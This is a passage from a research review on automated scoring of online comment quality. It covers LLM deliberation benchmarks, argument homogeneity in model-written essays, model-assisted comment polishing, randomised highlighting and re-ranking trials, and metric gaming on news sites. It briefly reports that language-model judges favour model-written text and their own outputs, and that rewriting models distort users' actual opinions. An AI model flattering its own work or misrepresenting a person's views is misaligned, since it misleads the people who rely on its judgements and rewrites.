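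The gain in DRI was less than a third of the human gain, and it is uncertain whether there was a general gain, because a confidence interval that allows for a different choice of topics runs from −0.004 to 0.076. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the underlying benchmark, likewise reports that the effects were not statistically significant after correction at the level of topics. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do better on concrete local questions than on contested values, which is plausible, but twelve topics are too few to establish it.

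The clearest difference is in diversity. The agents' answers started about a third as far apart as people's did, and even groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about half the human distance. Flechtner also emphasises that the agents moved apart while people moved closer together, but that contrast is weaker. The agents' distance grew by about 4 percent, and groups that start so close have little room to converge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also reports that deliberating human groups converged on some issues and diverged on others.

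To test whether a lack of diversity caused the poor results, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, giving each agent a viewpoint drawn from real participants' survey answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI still did not improve. The agents' agreement increased on considerations but not on preferences, whereas people discussing the same topics had converged more on preferences. Flechtner takes this as a sign that the models fit their reasons to their conclusions. But Flechtner had prompted each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, so the agents may have kept their preferences to follow instructions.

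A similar problem may affect the main study. The second survey showed each agent its earlier answers, and Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of an agent's position prevented most changes of side. The prompt may therefore account for some of the missing improvement.

The human comparison also has gaps. The AQuA figure for people comes from Europolis and the DRI figures from the twelve assemblies, so the study doesn't show how the two measures relate within any human group. Real forums also give people far more time than two turns each. Flechtner's results show that text can reach the human average on AQuA without the diversity of a human group or a reliable gain in DRI, but not that AQuA is useless for comments by people.

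*Beyond Polarization* gives some reason to think that the scored features matter more in discussions among people. In 116 groups with 617 participants, the support that people expressed in discussion predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, and the link was stronger when the statements were better justified. More novel arguments did not strengthen the link. A shift in opinion does not necessarily mean that the new opinion is better founded.

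### Many good texts, one argument

A site that scores comments one at a time can also end up with a page of good comments that all make the same argument. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repetition in *Argument Collapse*. They compared human-written essays, 1,039 from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums, with 23,381 essays on the same questions by models from five companies. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and labelled which arguments substantially overlapped. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 93 percent of test pairs.

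In the New York Times debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, but others argued, for example, that hygiene is relative to culture or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

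Asking a model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45 and 82 percent, but each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Giving a model one writer's main argument, background and tone is closer to how a commenter might use it, but this didn't help much either. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with an average of 18.4 percent when one model wrote on behalf of different people.

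These figures probably exaggerate the difference for comment sections, because editors invited the human writers, presumably to get different views, and ordinary commenters repeat one another more. Still, suppose fifty residents ask a model for a comment about Mill Street and most get a version of "try a barrier for six months, with exemptions". Each comment is relevant, gives a reason and makes a proposal. A site that highlights the three highest-scoring comments could show the same idea three times, while the bus driver's remark that the number 14 can't turn there stays at the bottom.

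The models' essays also followed a more fixed structure. In the New York Times set, a proposal came directly after 29.4 percent of the models' supporting paragraphs, compared with 12.3 percent of people's. People more often continued with further support. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 17.7 percent for models and 7.2 percent for people. AQuA gives proposals its largest weight, so the models' default way of writing may score well on it. But Kim and colleagues did not run AQuA on the essays, and their figures measure only what follows a supporting paragraph, not how many essays contained a proposal.

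Kim and colleagues tested six other automatic evaluators. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59 to 75 percent of debates. When a person and a model made the same main argument, five of the six preferred the model's essay in at least 89 percent of debates. Two of those five were trained on human preferences, so the self-preference of language-model judges probably doesn't fully explain the result. They measured diversity rather than quality, and a common argument may well be the better one. But a site that picks comments with such an evaluator will put unusual arguments at a disadvantage.

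### Altering and polishing people's comments

Researchers can also alter a human-written comment without changing its meaning. If the score changes, the program has scored at least one version wrongly, and researchers don't need a survey to find out. Early tests of this kind targeted toxicity classifiers. In 2017, researchers showed that small spelling changes could make an abusive comment look much less toxic to a widely used program, although readers would still have understood the abuse. Developers have since replaced the programs involved, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they showed early on that a classifier can do well on ordinary comments and fail on slightly altered ones.

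Polishing is harder to judge because it can really improve a comment. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) asked 103 people in India and the United States to write constructive replies to homophobic and Islamophobic threads. A randomly chosen group could have a language model rewrite their drafts, and could edit or reject the result. Other people then compared pairs of comments. They were about three times as likely to choose the comment written with the model's help as more constructive than the one written without it. When the model had written the comment by itself, they were 8.5 times as likely to choose it over one written without the model.

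These were human judgements, so the benefit isn't limited to higher automatic scores. A clear and polite comment is easier to answer. Rewriting also made comments more positive and less toxic, which would raise most automatic scores. But the model often distorted people's opinions, especially those between the extremes. Suppose Dana would accept a barrier in summer but dreads it in winter, and a model rewrites her comment as warm support for a "balanced solution". The new version may well score higher, but the council would learn less about what she needs.

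People and programs also judged comments somewhat differently. Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 and human participants choose between comments that weigh opposing views and comments that make a logical argument. Both chose the first kind more often, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times as likely as people to choose it. GPT-4's explanations emphasized politeness and balance, while people cared more about logic and facts. Someone who revises a comment to suit a model like GPT-4 might therefore remove some of what readers value.

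In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several language models improve argumentative texts. The models shortened student essays by about 5 to 37 percent on average but lengthened very short texts by about 40 percent. Most comments are short, so this kind of polishing would probably make them longer, which would help them on any score that increases with length. Language models also rated the rewritten texts higher for persuasion and coherence, but these ratings are weak evidence that a human reader would find the arguments better.

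Neither study ran AQuA on comments before and after polishing, or tested what commenters do when a site starts highlighting high scores. Shahid and colleagues asked their participants to be constructive and gave them the rewriting tool. But a resident who finds it hard to write in English might use a model just to be understood, and if many people did this, a site's average score could rise without anyone trying to raise it.

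## Randomised experiments on highlighting and re-ranking comments

When a site starts highlighting its highest-scoring comments, its discussions may improve for an unrelated reason, such as a quiet news week. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the highlighting, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The most direct test of AQuA took place in July 2024 on the German participation platform adhocracy+. The first version of *Supporting Online Discussions* only described the software, but the November 2025 version also reports the trial.

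### A label from a score and a label from a lottery

The researchers recruited 1,356 people in Germany through a market research company for a simulated citizens' assembly. For ten days, small groups discussed online whether Germany should allow active euthanasia or whether it should further restrict the sale of alcohol. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the platform. One version showed the three comments with the highest AQuA scores first, in light green, with the label "top comment". Another gave three random comments the same position, colour and label. A control group saw no top comments. Two more versions suggested comments for people to reply to.

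The random version matters because a label can affect commenters whichever comment it marks. Suppose the long comment about Mill Street turns green and later commenters write more carefully. They may be copying a good example that the score helped to find. But the label may also make them feel that somebody is paying attention, and a label on a randomly chosen comment would do that too. Comparing the random version with the control group shows the effect of labelling alone, and comparing the AQuA version with the random version shows how much choosing comments by score adds.

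| | Top comments by AQuA | Top comments at random | No top comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per person | 9.40 | 9.58 | 9.16 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 5.71 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Perceived rationality | 5.67 | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Perceived civility | 6.84 | 6.83 | 6.77 |
| "Contributions were marked as top comments" | 5.81 | 5.90 | 3.05 |

All rows except the first are survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants clearly noticed the labels, but none of the differences in the other four rows is statistically significant.

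The score may still have had an effect. The three groups had 791 members between them, enough to detect a large effect on participation but not a small one. Based on the published spread of the data, people who saw comments chosen by AQuA might write anywhere from about two fewer comments to one and a half more than people who saw randomly chosen ones. The true uncertainty is larger, because the analysis treated participants as independent even though people in the same discussion influence each other.

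Perceived rationality came closest to differing significantly between the versions. If the versions made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about 8 percent of the time. The researchers add that some differences between the AI-supported and random versions are significant in planned contrasts, which test a few chosen comparisons without strictly correcting for multiple testing. But planned contrasts require hypotheses made in advance, and the researchers had none specific enough. They compared three groups on six measures of participation, satisfaction, autonomy and quality. That gives 18 pairwise comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance alone.

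Civility was already 6.77 out of 7 without any labels, so it could hardly have improved. The trial therefore can't show whether highlighting would help in a comment section where people insult each other.

Survey answers also measure how a discussion seemed to its participants, which may differ from how good the comments were. The researchers had begun to code the comments as well. Their preliminary results suggest that the euthanasia discussions were better with top comments than in the other versions, and that it made no difference whether AQuA or chance had picked them. If this holds up, the improvement came from labelling some comments as top comments, however they were chosen.

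Choosing comments at random may have worked well here because most were decent, so nearly any of them could serve as an example. On a site with more abusive comments, random choice would sometimes put an insult at the top of the page, and choosing by score would help more.

### Asking people to reply

The two versions with suggested comments had clearer effects. In both, a pop-up window showed participants another person's comment and asked whether they wanted to reply. In one version, the suggestions were meant to oppose the participant's own position and were chosen by a classifier that had labelled positions correctly 74 percent of the time in an earlier test. In the other, the suggestions were random.

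People wrote an average of 12.71 comments with opposing suggestions and 12.98 with random ones, compared with 9.16 in the control group. They also perceived more reciprocity, scoring it 5.64 with opposing suggestions and 5.41 with random ones, compared with 4.97 in the control group. Opposing suggestions raised satisfaction with the discussion from 5.63 to 5.98. The pop-ups did not make people feel less free to choose what they did.

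Again, the program's choice of comment mattered less than the feature itself. A green label leaves readers to work out what to do with a good example, while the pop-up shows one person one comment and prompts them to reply. On Mill Street, the pop-up might have shown Dana's objection to the author of the long comment, who could easily have missed it. Some of the extra comments were presumably answers to the pop-up, and an increase in replies doesn't necessarily improve their quality. But a site that judged the feature by the average AQuA score of its comments might have missed the benefit altogether, because AQuA gives slightly lower scores to comments that reply to others.

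### Ten different comments under the same article

Jigsaw, the Google unit which built the toxicity classifier Perspective, has also developed classifiers for qualities that a site might want to promote. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) tested three of these, for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*. Jigsaw's definition of constructiveness excludes disrespect and provocation. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking questions to understand a person or topic better.

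The researchers showed 460 American news readers mock-ups of the comments under two New York Times articles: a political opinion piece with 1,317 comments and a list of restaurants with 556. Each reader saw ten comments per article. The control group saw the newest comments, as the newspaper's site displayed them. The other groups saw the ten comments, excluding replies, that scored highest on one of the attributes. The groups therefore read different comments, rather than the same ones in a different order.

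On the political article, the pages picked for constructiveness and curiosity did better than the control page:

| | Newest comments | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Informative (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Interesting (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

The gain in trustworthiness is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change that only affects which comments people see. But readers still expected newcomers to get a hostile reception, and they were no more likely to say they would read the comments on a similar article in future.

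On the restaurant article, constructiveness raised informativeness from 2.98 to 3.33. Personal stories raised it by nearly as much, although they had made no significant difference on politics. Readers choosing where to eat valued accounts of other people's meals, whereas some readers of the political discussion saw personal stories as emotional or biased. Curiosity had been successful on politics, but its page was the least informative of the four restaurant pages, since questions about a restaurant don't tell readers whether the food is good.

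This is some evidence against using the same weights for every discussion. AQuA takes points off for a genuine question on any topic, yet readers of the political article liked the comments picked for curiosity about as much as those picked for constructiveness. The evidence is limited because the comments with the highest curiosity scores probably contained much more than a question. They were also all top-level comments, so they couldn't have included a reply like the question to Dana.

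Length was also a problem here. The constructiveness pages had the longest comments, and while some readers found them thoughtful, many disliked having to read so much. One called it "a little exhausting to read it all". A classifier that favours long comments may therefore put off readers even if it agrees well with coders, whose job is to read everything.

Each rule produced only one page per article, so the political result for constructiveness is based on ten comments, however many people read them. A different opinion piece might have given a different result. Saltz and colleagues work for Jigsaw and were testing its classifiers.

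A deeper limitation is that Jigsaw trained the classifiers to predict how readers would perceive a comment, and the experiment also measured readers' perceptions, so a comment that only looked well reasoned could do well on both. Nobody checked whether the comments that seemed more trustworthy were also more accurate. Still, Jigsaw selected roughly the top 1 percent of the political comments, where rare but large scoring errors would do the most damage, and found no sign that the score had stopped working there.

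The Jigsaw and adhocracy+ results probably differ in part because Jigsaw changed more of what participants saw. It replaced every comment on the page and compared the result with an ordinary, rather hostile comment section. In the German adhocracy+ trial, AQuA chose only three comments to highlight, and participants could still read all the others. They also spent ten days in polite conversation, which probably shaped their opinion of the discussion more than the three highlighted comments did.

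### What a good comment does to the next one

Highlighting could improve a discussion even if nobody cares about being highlighted, because people tend to answer in the tone others use with them. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested this tendency with 3,303 supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain. Participants wrote their position on a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which the survey attributed to another social media user, and participants replied to it.

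The researchers randomly varied the counterargument in four ways. It was respectful or sarcastic, cited evidence or only expressed feelings such as anger or sadness, and signalled openness to compromise or ruled it out. It also presented its author as a supporter of the participant's party or of the rival party, or mentioned no party. Three people coded the replies, and their agreement on justification (alpha = 0.83) was far higher than coders' agreement on argumentation in the Yle comments. A reply counted as high quality if it gave a clearly linked reason or showed willingness to compromise, and contained neither disrespect nor an attack on a party.

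A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. Leaving out the party added four or five points. From these effects, the researchers estimate that the best combination gets a high-quality reply 47 percent of the time and the worst 24 percent. Among the roughly 150 people who got each combination, the observed shares were 47 and 29 percent.

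Showing one quality also improved others in the replies. People were less rude to someone who cited evidence, and they gave more reasons to someone who was open to compromise. Evidence and openness helped about as much when the counterargument was sarcastic as when it wasn't, so a rude comment with a good reason may still be worth highlighting.

None of this changed anyone's position on the issue, or how certain they were of it. Evidence and respect did make people more willing to accept that others could have valid reasons for disagreeing. That is a gain if the goal of discussion is mutual understanding, but the experiment doesn't support the hope that better arguments will win people over.

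To signal openness, GPT-4 only added a statement that the writer disagreed but was willing to discuss the matter further. The argument stayed the same, but participants thought it was better and its author better informed. This complicates the earlier distinction between reasoning and markers. A statement like this is easy to add and could raise a comment's score without improving its reasoning, yet still lead to a better reply. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues studied only a single exchange, so it is unclear whether the statement would keep working once every commenter used it.

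The comparison was also between extremes. A sarcastic, emotional and uncompromising comment is fairly common on social media, but on a moderated site like Yle's, most of the comments that highlighting pushes down are already civil, so replies would probably improve less there.

### Six months of re-ranked feeds

Researchers use browser extensions to test re-ranking on real platforms in field experiments. The extension reorders what the platform sends to a participant's computer before it appears on the screen, so researchers don't need the platform's permission.

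*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of changing people's feeds with the platforms' own ranking, over six months around the 2024 American presidential election, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Two of the five re-ranked both posts and comments with Jigsaw's classifiers. One moved up items that scored well on attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content. Both moved items by an average of about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

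The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. Promoting good content alone reduced it by 0.015 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Demoting toxic content as well brought the reduction to 0.042, which is significant. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, and Stray and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish the two with these data. The results therefore don't show that demoting toxic content matters more than promoting good content.

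The effects are small. Across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, from an average of around 40. In a shorter experiment with 1,256 users of X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*) used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving these posts down for ten days reduced the gap by 2.1 degrees. They also found that ranking could raise polarization, which makes it more credible that the order of posts causes the change.

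Small effects could matter on a platform with millions of users, and the true effects are probably larger than those measured, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. But neither experiment shows that discussions became more deliberative, because people can feel warmer towards the other party without hearing good reasons from it. The version that promoted good content and demoted toxic content increased general trust in other people, but had no significant effect on empathy with the other party's supporters or on knowledge of the news.

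Stray and colleagues checked what their classifiers were rewarding and dropped some of them as a result. They had planned to include a classifier for nuance, but it mostly measured comment length, which they attributed to poor training data. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity and sexual content, which flagged too many constructive comments.

### Raising the score without offering a reward

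*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve discussion by preparing people for it rather than by highlighting comments. The main outcome was a version of the DQI. The 1,173 American participants first read about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and were then randomly assigned to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and had them consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own. A control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text chat in groups of three.

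Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than groups that had watched the video. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the video groups' median, where 50 percent would mean no effect. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, and written reflection had no detectable benefit. The chatbot helped mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. In groups without opposing views, quality was about the same whatever people had done beforehand.

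Participants in this experiment had no reason to aim for a high DQI score, because the researchers applied the DQI only to the transcripts. A rise in the score is therefore better evidence of a real improvement than the same rise on a site that rewards high scores. However, the same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. People may have picked up phrases or habits of argument from the chatbot that Gemma 4 then rated highly, much as GPT-6-sol seemed to overrate its own debates. The researchers compared the scores with those of a second model, checked 108 messages by hand, and report good agreement. But 108 messages across three conditions are too few to rule out a small bias in favour of one condition.

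The effects were weaker in the participants' own reports. Just before the discussion, those who had talked to the chatbot said they understood the other side's reasons better than the other two groups did. After the discussion, the groups answered most questions similarly. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance, and that the others caught up by having one. If so, the chatbot improved the discussion itself, but participants ended up the same on most measures as they would have without it.

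### Why adaptation escapes these experiments

These experiments all measure how people respond to what they see or do, over periods from a few minutes to six months. Writers had little chance in any of them to learn what raises a score and adapt their comments.

| Experiment | How long | What participants wrote | What they could learn about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top comments on adhocracy+ | 10 days | About 9 comments each | Which comments got the label |
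| Jigsaw's pages of ten comments | A few minutes | Survey answers | Nothing |
| Replies to GPT-4's counterarguments | One exchange | One reply | Nothing |
| Re-ranked social media feeds | Six months | Ordinary posts and comments | Almost nothing |
| Reflection before a group chat | About 30 minutes | Chat messages | Nothing |

Six months would be long enough for people to adapt, but the browser extension changed only what participants themselves saw. A thoughtful Reddit comment moved up on the screens of a few participants at most, and everyone else saw it where Reddit had put it. The commenter got no more replies or votes than before, and so had nothing to adapt to, however long the experiment ran.

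Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out such incentives, which they expect to help. They argue that politicians and journalists might produce more constructive content if major platforms promoted it. That is possible, but the same incentive would have rewarded padding if the nuance classifier had stayed in. The experiment supports neither prediction, because it measured how a ranking affected readers while authors were still writing for a different one.

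The German trial came closest, because participants wrote for the same people who saw the labels. But they had only ten days, and with three top places at a time, most of them would rarely have seen their own comments there. They also had trouble telling whether a program was involved. People who saw random top comments rated how far artificial intelligence had supported the discussion at 4.50 out of 7 on average, while those who saw AQuA's choices rated it at 4.20.

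The random version would be just as useful in a longer trial. Writers can learn what scores well on AQuA only in the version where AQuA determines the labels, so adaptation should appear as a widening gap in scores between the two versions. Coders who didn't know which version the comments came from could then check whether the reasoning had improved along with the scores.

Such a trial would have to assign whole communities to one version or the other. If a newspaper randomised individual readers, they would still meet in the same threads, and those who had learned what earns a label would influence the rest. If it randomised articles, commenters would take their habits from one article to the next. A publisher with twenty local sites could randomise the sites, but it would have only twenty units to compare, however many people commented. The publisher would also have to keep the scoring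 rule unchanged for months, even if some writers had clearly worked it out.

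## What happened in comment sections that rank or pick comments

Newspapers have picked and ranked comments for years, and their commenters keep the same accounts and often want an audience. Researchers can follow these people through far more comments than any experiment has collected. But newspapers didn't choose at random whose comments to highlight, so there is no reliable comparison group. Researchers have also mostly measured quality with a program, often one trained on the judgments of the same editors whose choices they were studying.

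### New York Times Picks

Moderators at The New York Times read comments before publishing them and give a "Pick" badge to those they find most interesting or thoughtful. Picks show the effect of highlighting comments when there is no score to game, because people choose them. Wang and Diakopoulos (2021), in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, analysed 13.2 million comments the newspaper published between December 2007 and October 2015. About 2.5 percent were Picks, and one commenter in ten received at least one.

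Because 13 million comments were too many to rate by hand, the researchers trained a program to estimate how likely each comment was to be a Pick, and used this probability as its quality score. The program's inputs were a comment's length, vocabulary, readability, toxicity scores, and number of recommendations and replies. As a check, crowd workers rated 200 comments from 1 to 5. Picks averaged 3.80 and the others 3.10, and the program's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings. The researchers had built four candidate programs and kept the one that was worst at predicting Picks, because its scores matched the crowd workers' ratings most closely.

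They then compared the last comment people wrote before a Pick with the first one they wrote after it:

| | Median score before | Median score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Pick | 0.3530 | 0.3630 | 0.0100 |
| Second Pick | 0.3680 | 0.3703 | 0.0023 |
| Third Pick | 0.3655 | 0.3695 | 0.0040 |

The gain after a first Pick is small. It is about 7 percent of the difference between the median Pick's score and the median score of other comments, which is 0.141. A random comment from just after a first Pick scores higher than a random one from just before it 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. By the sixth comment after the Pick, scores were back to their earlier level. The gain after a second Pick could easily be due to chance.

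Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to have more ordinary ones around them, doesn't explain the gain. It would explain a drop from the picked comment to the next one, but Wang and Diakopoulos left out the picked comment and compared the comments before and after it, which regression to the mean affects equally.

However, editors may have picked people who were already improving. Someone learning to write good comments is more likely to get a Pick after improving somewhat than at the start, and might have kept improving without the Pick. Comments generally scored lower the longer their authors had been on the site, but a minority of authors could still have improved. The analysis covers only one comment before each Pick, which isn't enough to show whether a writer's scores were already rising.

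Wang and Diakopoulos also matched each picked comment with one that had the same score, written by somebody who never received a Pick. The unpicked writers' scores fell slightly afterwards, but the comparison is biased toward finding an effect of Picks. Anyone who later improved enough to earn a Pick was excluded from the matched group, which left people who did not improve much. Also, when an editor picks one of two comments with equal scores, the picked one is probably better in some way that the score doesn't capture, and its author may be a better writer.

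The groups of commenters measured before and after the Pick also differ a little. People whose first comment became a Pick have later comments but no earlier ones, and newcomers tend to score higher than regulars. This alone could raise the median slightly, which matters because the gain was only 0.010. However, the matched group may have had a similar imbalance, and its scores still fell.

Other problems could have hidden part of a real effect. The newspaper did not email people when it picked their comments, so some may not have known. The data also leave out rejected comments, which made up about one in seven comments in an earlier study of the complete records.

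Even if Picks caused the gain, it is unclear what improved. The score measures resemblance to past Picks, so a writer could raise it by writing more words. Recommendations and replies also count towards it, and they depend partly on how early someone posts. Nobody hand-rated the comments written before and after a Pick. Wang and Diakopoulos describe their result as a correlation and call for controlled experiments.

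Replies to Picks scored slightly higher than replies to other comments, with medians of 0.2975 and 0.2885. In a regression, the badge added only 0.0016 to a reply's predicted score, while the typical difference in quality between a Pick and another comment added about 0.0075, nearly five times as much. People who reply to good comments may already be better writers, but the result is consistent with the experiment in which people wrote better replies to GPT-4's counterarguments when those counterarguments were better.

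### Whole discussions on a Dutch news site

A small improvement among the few people whose comments get picked may do little for the discussion as a whole. *The Impact of Featuring Comments in Online Discussions* (Waterschoot, van den Hemel and van den Bosch, 2024) compared 2023 discussions on the Dutch news site NU.nl under 143 articles where moderators had featured comments and 66 where they had featured none. Unlike the New York Times data, the NU.nl data included comments that moderators had rejected.

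The researchers split discussions with featured comments at the time moderators featured the first one. They split the other discussions 123 minutes after publication, the median time at which moderators first featured a comment.

| | Featured comments, before → after | No featured comments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by moderators | 23.5% → 20.9% | 23.3% → 22.2% |
| Flagged by users | 9.7% → 9.7% | 9.1% → 10.1% |
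| Good enough to feature, according to a program | 14.4% → 8.3% | 14.0% → 8.9% |
| Published comments per discussion | 213 → 207 | 223 → 126 |

Quality fell in much the same way in both groups, and none of the differences in quality after the split was statistically significant. However, the discussions with featured comments lasted longer. Featuring comments may keep people talking, but moderators may also have been more willing to feature comments in discussions they expected to last. The two groups looked alike before the split, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

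This is consistent with the New York Times result. Moderators featured 1,235 of the 86,157 comments in these discussions, or 1.4 percent, and an improvement as small as the one after a first Pick would not show up in the average of everyone else's comments.

### What editors pick and what readers recommend

Readers of The New York Times can recommend comments too, and those with the most recommendations appear as Reader Picks, according to the newspaper's help page, *The Comments Section*. *The comment gap* (Juarez Miro, 2022) compared 563 of the editors' choices with 400 of the readers'. Only 17.2 percent of the comments were on both lists. Readers favoured direct and confrontational comments that matched their own views, while editors chose more articulate and conciliatory ones and a wider range of opinions, according to a summary of the results in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic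 Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024).

*News Values, Cognitive Biases, and Partisan Incivility in Comment Sections* (Muddiman and Stroud, 2017) found a similar pattern in 9.6 million comments on the same site. Partisan and uncivil words raised the number of recommendations a comment received but also made readers more likely to report it as abusive. Swearing lowered a comment's chance of becoming a Pick.

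Böwing and Gildersleve studied 1.2 million comments on the site of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, where staff and volunteers pin selected comments to the top. The staff and volunteers pinned comments that were positive in tone, prompt, complex and directly addressed to someone. Readers instead preferred comments that stayed close to the article and came from authors with many followers. Only comments that start a thread could be pinned.

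A program that learns from Picks therefore learns the taste of one group of editors, and a ranking by votes reflects that of whoever votes. On Mill Street, drivers might vote up a jab at the council and an editor would probably pick the long comment about the barrier, but we couldn't tell from either choice whether Dana got a fair hearing.

### When the reward is a vote

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) suggests that votes can make comments worse. The study used 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four sites, including CNN and the right-wing news site Breitbart. The researchers trained a program to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its words alone, and treated the prediction as the quality of the text. They then paired comments of nearly identical quality from users with similar histories. One comment in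 each pair was well rated, with a share of up-votes in the top quarter for its site, and the other was poorly rated, with a share in the bottom quarter. The researchers compared the next three comments each user wrote. A poorly rated comment could still have mostly up-votes, since the cut-off was 73 percent on CNN and 96 percent on Breitbart.

After a poor rating, people wrote worse comments, posted about 30 percent more often, and became more likely to downvote others. After a good rating, people posted about 20 percent more often, but their comments did not get consistently better. People who received no votes posted less. Cheng and colleagues suggested that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them.

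Regression to the mean is a real concern here. Poorly rated comments on CNN had an average text score of 0.810 before matching, and the matched ones averaged 0.828. Matching therefore selected poorly rated comments that were somewhat better than usual, so we would expect the same people's later comments to score lower. By the same logic, people who wrote well-rated comments should have improved, because their matched comments were worse than usual, but they did not clearly do so. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The text score was also a weak measure, explaining only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of 171 comments.

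Votes were also an imperfect measure of the text, apparently because readers were voting on the commenter as well. After someone posted a poorly rated comment on CNN, their next comments in the same thread got a share of up-votes 48 percentage points lower than the wording predicted.

Newer work is more favourable to positive feedback. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that Reddit users who received many up-votes, or an award called gold, went on to write more popular posts than they would have otherwise. Up-votes had a stronger effect on newcomers. But popularity is a poor sign of good reasoning if readers like confrontation, and these users may have learned to please the crowd.

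The best evidence that rewards change behaviour comes from an experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Good Question!*, a study of 22,856 users, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave an anonymous up-vote to randomly chosen new questions. Within four weeks, users who received one were 6.3 percent more likely to ask another question and 12.9 percent more likely to answer someone else's question. A second up-vote had no additional effect. The study measured how much people contributed, not the quality of their contributions.

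### Yahoo! JAPAN ranks by constructiveness

Yahoo! JAPAN News went further than the newspapers by letting a program rank comments by quality. To prepare for this, in *Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments*, Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura (2019) asked crowd workers whether each comment was constructive. A constructive comment had to be relevant, free of slander and do at least one of four things: try to start a discussion, support an objective point with facts, offer a new idea or describe an unusual experience. Ten workers judged each training comment, and its score was the number who said yes.

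The service had been ranking comments mainly by "likes" and "dislikes". Fujita and colleagues compared 5,000 comments with the best feedback to 5,000 random ones, and the two groups had almost identical distributions of constructiveness scores. The correlation between feedback and constructiveness was −0.0036. Sorting comments by length worked much better than sorting them by likes, and a trained program worked better than both.

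*A Case Study of In-House Competition for Ranking Constructive Comments* (Kobayashi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2021) reports that in preliminary tests, long comments tended to be rated as constructive when they weren't. The existing training comments were at most 125 Japanese characters long, while the service also had comments of up to 400. This looks like extremal Goodhart, because a link between length and constructiveness among short comments seems not to have held among longer ones. These errors were also the most visible, since long comments take up more of the page.

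The team had workers label about 9,900 longer comments, for a total of 59,120, and used four fifths of them for training. It then invited employees to compete to write the best ranking program. It scored entries by how closely they reproduced the workers' ranking of comments within each article, on a scale where 100 is perfect and the top places count most. It added a second test with only long comments to expose entries that simply favoured length.

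Three experts on the comment service later ranked the programs' lists for 66 articles according to which list the service should show its users:

| Program | All comments | Long comments only | Experts' average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.63 | 86.74 | 3.86 |
| Model-4 | 83.60 | 82.15 | 3.64 |
| Model-14 | 82.53 | 88.77 | 3.41 |
| Model-17 | 83.86 | 88.24 | 3.11 |

Model-4 had the best result on the main test when the competition closed, but it ranked long comments worse than the baseline did, which only the second test showed. Model-17, submitted after the deadline, improved on the baseline by 2.73 percent and also did well on long comments. The experts reported that it made few serious errors, and the service adopted it.

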